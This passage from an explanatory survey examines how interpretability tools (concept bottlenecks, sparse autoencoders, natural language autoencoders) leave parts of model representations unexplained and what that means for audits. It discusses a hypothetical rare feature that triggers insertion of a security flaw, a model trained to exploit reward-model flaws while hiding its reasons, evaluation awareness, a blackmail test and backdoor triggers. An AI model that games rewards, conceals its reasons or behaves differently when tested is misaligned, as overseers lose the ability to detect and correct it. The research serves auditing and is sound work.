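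Other concepts stay partly in the residual because a single direction can't fully capture them. If hues form an even ring and the auditor names only one direction in its plane, that direction captures half of the ring's variance. The other half stays in the residual, where the auditor could mistake it for an unrelated concept.

Nonlinear structure is harder to notice. Suppose two entries of a representation record whether each of two people agrees with a proposal, as 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The product of the entries is −1 when the two people disagree and 1 otherwise, and it is uncorrelated with either entry. No linear probe can find this product, although a later layer could easily compute it.

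Through leakage, a named score can also carry unnamed information. A bird classifier might give "black wings" a score of 0.97 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both scores mean yes, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the two species apart, which the colour of their wings doesn't allow. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this using mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If *C* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* the model's representation of it and *Y* the answer to the task, the representation leaks when

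*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

A similar definition replaces *Y* with another concept to cover information about that concept. Leakage can be severe even when the residual is zero, so a small residual doesn't show that the named concepts carry only what their names suggest.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The residual of an SAE is its reconstruction error, *h* − *ĥ*, which researchers often call dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked how much of this error a linear regression could predict from the representation *h*. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 representations of ordinary text.

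A *linear* regression is used because it should pick up missing features. If the dictionary lacks a direction *a* with score *z*, the error contains *za*, and the regression can predict this part as long as *z* is linearly readable from *h*. The regression will miss errors that depend on the input in more complicated ways.

The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. They explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and less for larger dictionaries. Shi and colleagues point out that this second figure is an average over coordinates, not the predictable share of the total error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, when the number of active features was held fixed.

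New SAEs trained on the two parts of the error left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the unpredictable part, and their features for the unpredictable part were harder to interpret. The difference in unexplained variance is small, but it fits the idea that the predictable part contains more features the original dictionary hadn't learned. Both parts worsened the model's next-word predictions in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise. A slower and better search for the active features reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, which suggests that the SAE's simple encoder isn't the main cause.

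Larger dictionaries help less and less. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance, for a dictionary of *D* directions, as

0.186 + 2.708 *D*^(−0.317)

By this formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 directions to about a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary, however large, reduces it below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and nobody has proved that it exists. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so an auditor can predict which passages will have the least complete lists of active features.

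Published estimates of dark matter vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Shi and colleagues collected four:

| Model | What the researchers measured | Amount left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of the representations | At most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance that even an unlimited dictionary would miss, by extrapolation | 18.6% |
| An 18-layer language model | Influence on the output that passes through reconstruction errors | 39% |
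| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the researchers found their own explanation unsatisfying | About 75% |

Nobody can convert one of these figures into another. The 39% comes from a graph that traces influence from the input, through features in successive layers, to the output. A path counts as unexplained if it touches a reconstruction error at any step. An older method left 63% unexplained, but its paths were also longer, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 2.3. If every step is equally likely to meet an error, the chance per step fell only from about 24% to 19%. A second score for the same graphs also rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80.

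### Small variance, large effect

Even a very small residual by variance can contain something that decides the output. Suppose a representation has 1,000 directions, each with a typical standard deviation of σ, so the total variance is 1,000σ². One more feature is active on 1 input in 10,000, with a strength of 10σ. It adds

(1/10,000) × (10σ)² = 0.01σ²

to the variance, or 0.001% of the total. A dictionary that explains 99.9% of the variance could leave out a hundred such features.

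Suppose the model takes some action, such as inserting a security flaw into code, whenever a certain weighted sum of the representation exceeds 4σ. The sum has a weight of 0.8 on the rare feature and small weights on the others, whose squares sum to 0.36. On ordinary inputs, the sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.6σ, so it almost never gets near 4σ. When the feature is active, the sum jumps to about 8σ and the model acts. The feature alone determines whether the flaw appears, but it has almost no effect on any average over ordinary text.

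Trained models show similar mismatches. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study of directions chosen for their effect on which words a model produces, now or later in the text. For a typical concept, the best combination of 16 such directions contained only 6% to 7% of the variance of the concept's vector. When the researchers replaced this component with that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the much larger remainder instead, it appeared in only 5%. The smaller component's greater effect is unsurprising given how the researchers chose the directions, but variance alone would have suggested the opposite.

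Conversely, Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the greatest variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, explain one reason why variance misleads. They discuss a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, an easy one whose answer was a linear function of the input and a hard one whose answer was highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and its last step read both answers from the same layer in the same way. In that layer, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the leading principal components showed clear clusters for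 the easy answer and almost no trace of the hard one.

Part of the gap arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training the network on the hard question beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. A nonlinear feature can also have several internal forms that no linear map converts into one another, and a large network may use many of them at once, which spreads the feature's variance thinly across them.

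The bias also distorts comparisons between models. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and quite unlike one trained only on the hard question. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and for features that are rare in the training data. A plan to mislead a user is probably both rarer and more complicated than the topic of a conversation. If so, the plan should take up less variance than the topic, though nobody tested that in these experiments.

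### Three measures of coverage

A claim that named concepts "cover" most of a model can refer to variance, predictions or a particular behaviour. Variance explained compares the squared length of the residual with the total variance. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs reports the share of the prediction, which compares the named and unnamed contributions to the model's output scores. To measure the effect on a behaviour, an auditor removes the residual on inputs where the behaviour occurs and checks whether the behaviour changes.

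The rare feature from the example gets very different results on these measures:

| Measure | Importance of the rare feature |
|---|---|
| Variance, over all inputs | 0.001% |
| Share of the prediction, averaged over all inputs | 0.009% |
| Share of the prediction, on inputs that activate the feature | 94% |
| Effect on the security flaw, on inputs that activate the feature | Removing the feature prevents the flaw |

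Averaging causes most of the difference. Tests that replace a representation with its reconstruction and measure the model's average prediction loss have the same weakness. Even if omitting the feature increased the loss by 5 on every input that activates it, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

Measuring the effect on a behaviour is the most relevant of these tests for an audit, but also the hardest, because the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have inputs that trigger it. The result can depend on what replaces the residual. Some researchers set the removed activity to zero and others set it to its average, and Shi and colleagues warn that the resulting scores aren't comparable. A high score applies only to the behaviour tested. Named concepts that explain how a model refuses dangerous requests may explain little about how it writes code.

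### Whether to allow leakage

Guide Labs accepted a weaker bottleneck in Steerling-8B because a model without the remainder made worse predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga, who counts such bypasses as a form of leakage, defends this kind of choice because real concept lists are almost never complete. Formally, a list is complete if

*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0

which means that someone who knows the concepts *C* learns almost nothing more about the answer *Y* from the full input *X*.

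His main example uses photographs of 200 bird species and a list of only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck, trained to predict the species from the correct concept values, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. The two recognised the named concepts about equally well.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The unnamed part must contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and the information in each named concept must be in the component that changes when a person corrects that concept (localisation). To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for wrong answers when the model is given the correct value of every concept. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved the hybrid model's predictions. An ordinary network trained with the same penalty, but with no loss for predicting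 concepts, learned to use chosen neurons roughly in line with the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the five largest weights that each model uses to identify a species. The hybrid and strict models shared 4.3 of the five on average, almost as many as two strict models trained with different seeds. He concludes that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way. But this comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers, which can be large even if each has a small weight. They presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, yet they would rarely appear in an audit that listed the five largest weights.

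He also argues that a leak-free model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong for a strict bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values, because those values fully determine the prediction, even though the list may be too short to identify the bird. Someone auditing a high-stakes system could reasonably prefer a complete explanation to higher accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions don't make corrections safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a later paper he co-authored, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a concept can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly.

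Correcting a model's concept scores can make its predictions less accurate. Suppose a model predicts whether a bird has black wings. Its score for that concept is wrong 10% of the time, but an unnamed variable marks these errors and the last step reverses the marked scores, so every prediction is right. If a reviewer corrects the wrong scores, the unnamed variable stays the same, so the last step reverses the corrected scores and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. This example meets both conditions exactly if black and other wings are equally common and the score is wrong equally often for each.

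People who review a model's concepts will usually correct only a few of them, so Verghese and colleagues tested how predictions change as concepts are corrected one at a time. They used the same bird photographs, 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and 512 random orders of correction. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty did slightly better once every concept was correct, but in 91.2% of the orders, their prediction loss was higher at some point than before any correction. Adding a penalty for each correction that makes the prediction worse reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%.

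These percentages count any increase in average loss, however small. The largest increase during correction averaged 0.0054 with the original penalty and 0.0004 with both penalties, so most partial corrections did little harm in this task. They did more harm when the concept list left out more of the relevant information, which could be a problem for audits that use short lists.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the unnamed variables when someone corrects a concept. Their model treats named and unnamed variables as jointly normal and learns their covariances. With one named variable *c* and one unnamed variable *r*, correcting *c* by an amount *d* shifts the expected value of *r* by

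*d* · cov(*c*, *r*) / var(*c*)

If the covariance is half the variance of *c*, correcting *c* by 2 moves *r* by 1. The researchers report that, with shortened concept lists, the method was more accurate than competing models and corrections remained effective. The method keeps the two parts consistent, but the reviewer can't use it to find out what *r* means.

### Using dictionaries to find new concepts

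To learn what the unnamed variables mean, an auditor needs a method that can suggest concepts nobody has listed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are well suited to this. They reviewed two large evaluations in which SAEs did not outperform simpler methods. One covered 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and SAE features gave no advantage over an ordinary probe. The other covered 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including a probe and a plain request to a language model, detected them better than SAEs did. Prompting and finetuning were also better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.

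In all these tasks, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. With labelled examples, a probe can use the whole representation, while an SAE's reconstruction can lose information from that representation but cannot add any. To find concepts that nobody has labelled, researchers have trained SAEs on news headlines and looked for features that predict how many readers respond. A similar study of speeches in the United States Congress found features for tax cuts for the wealthy and for complaints that Congress had failed to act.

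Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for unexpected biases in the same way. The division between known and unknown concepts explains the published results well, but their paper compares only two successful applications with two negative evaluations. A feature's name is also only a hypothesis, because descriptions can score well even for untrained networks.

### Describing a representation in words

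Anthropic's natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a representation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original representation from those passages alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate.

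This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalise the verbaliser for straying far from that style. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowers the score only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a hidden code. Many different texts therefore describe a representation about equally well, although these variants agree in meaning.

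Anthropic uses the method in audits before it releases new models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began its answer, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A list of concepts chosen in advance would probably not have included "this user's first language is really Russian".

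Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which an AI agent had to discover why a model behaved oddly. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Its training included invented documents listing 52 such flaws, and it had learned to act on 47 of them while hiding its reasons. For example, it added chocolate to recipes.

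Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the cause of the model's odd habits without seeing any of its training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. The SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. However, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions did not help agents find more of the odd habits, and its descriptions of a later layer never mentioned reward models.

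The comparison gives the verbaliser one advantage. It began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained information from the invented documents, whereas the researchers trained the SAE from scratch on general text. The verbaliser may have added some of this information to what it read from the representation. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to say what the model was representing at a particular word, though it hardly matters to one looking for leads.

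### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the representation, but not that the text is true. A number plate likewise identifies a car without describing it.

The verbaliser often makes verifiable mistakes. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring words. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reward favours truth to some extent, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. All these tests concern claims about the text,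 which anyone can read, and nobody can check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is an important case. The researchers described 50 random words from each transcript and counted a transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. When the researchers made the evaluation prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

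Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same changes, even if the model had no belief about being tested. They raise a similar doubt about an experiment in which the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model. The model then stopped giving the answers described in the prompt as rewarded. This shows that the added vector affects the model's choice, but the vector could represent an instruction just as well as a belief.

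### What the descriptions leave out

A natural language autoencoder has an unnamed residual too, since 20% to 40% of the variance is lost in the conversion into words. Its reward is also a form of variance explained. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether training on this reward preserves the information that auditors need. They trained several versions on Qwen3-8B and checked them repeatedly along the way.

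In one test, Qwen3-8B dated books more accurately from descriptions of its own representations than from the original text, so the descriptions brought out information it couldn't otherwise report. Scores on all the tests rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for revealing how the model solved mathematical problems, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces such information with details more useful for reconstruction.

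The rare feature in the worked example would be a difficult case. It makes up about 9% of the representation's squared length on an input that activates it, so the verbaliser would be rewarded for mentioning it. But Bazzani and Mossing's basic training run used 500 steps with batches of 256, so the feature would appear at most about 13 times. The verbaliser would have to describe it mainly from what it had already learned as a language model.

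Auditors often examine finetuned models, and training a new autoencoder for each one takes a lot of compute. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on an original model also work on lightly finetuned versions, with little loss in variance explained. But variance explained is an average, so a new behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would barely change it. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

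The computation required also limits coverage. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position is impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Sampling 50 words from a long transcript can miss the important passage. This apparently happened in a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, where the descriptions gave less evidence that Claude was aware of being tested than its own writing did.

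Bazzani and Mossing averaged the representations of neighbouring words and described the average. This made it easier to detect when a model had invented a result, because the signs were present throughout the invented passage. But a word that a model had learned to conceal became harder to recover, because it showed up mainly at the start of the reply and the averaging diluted it.
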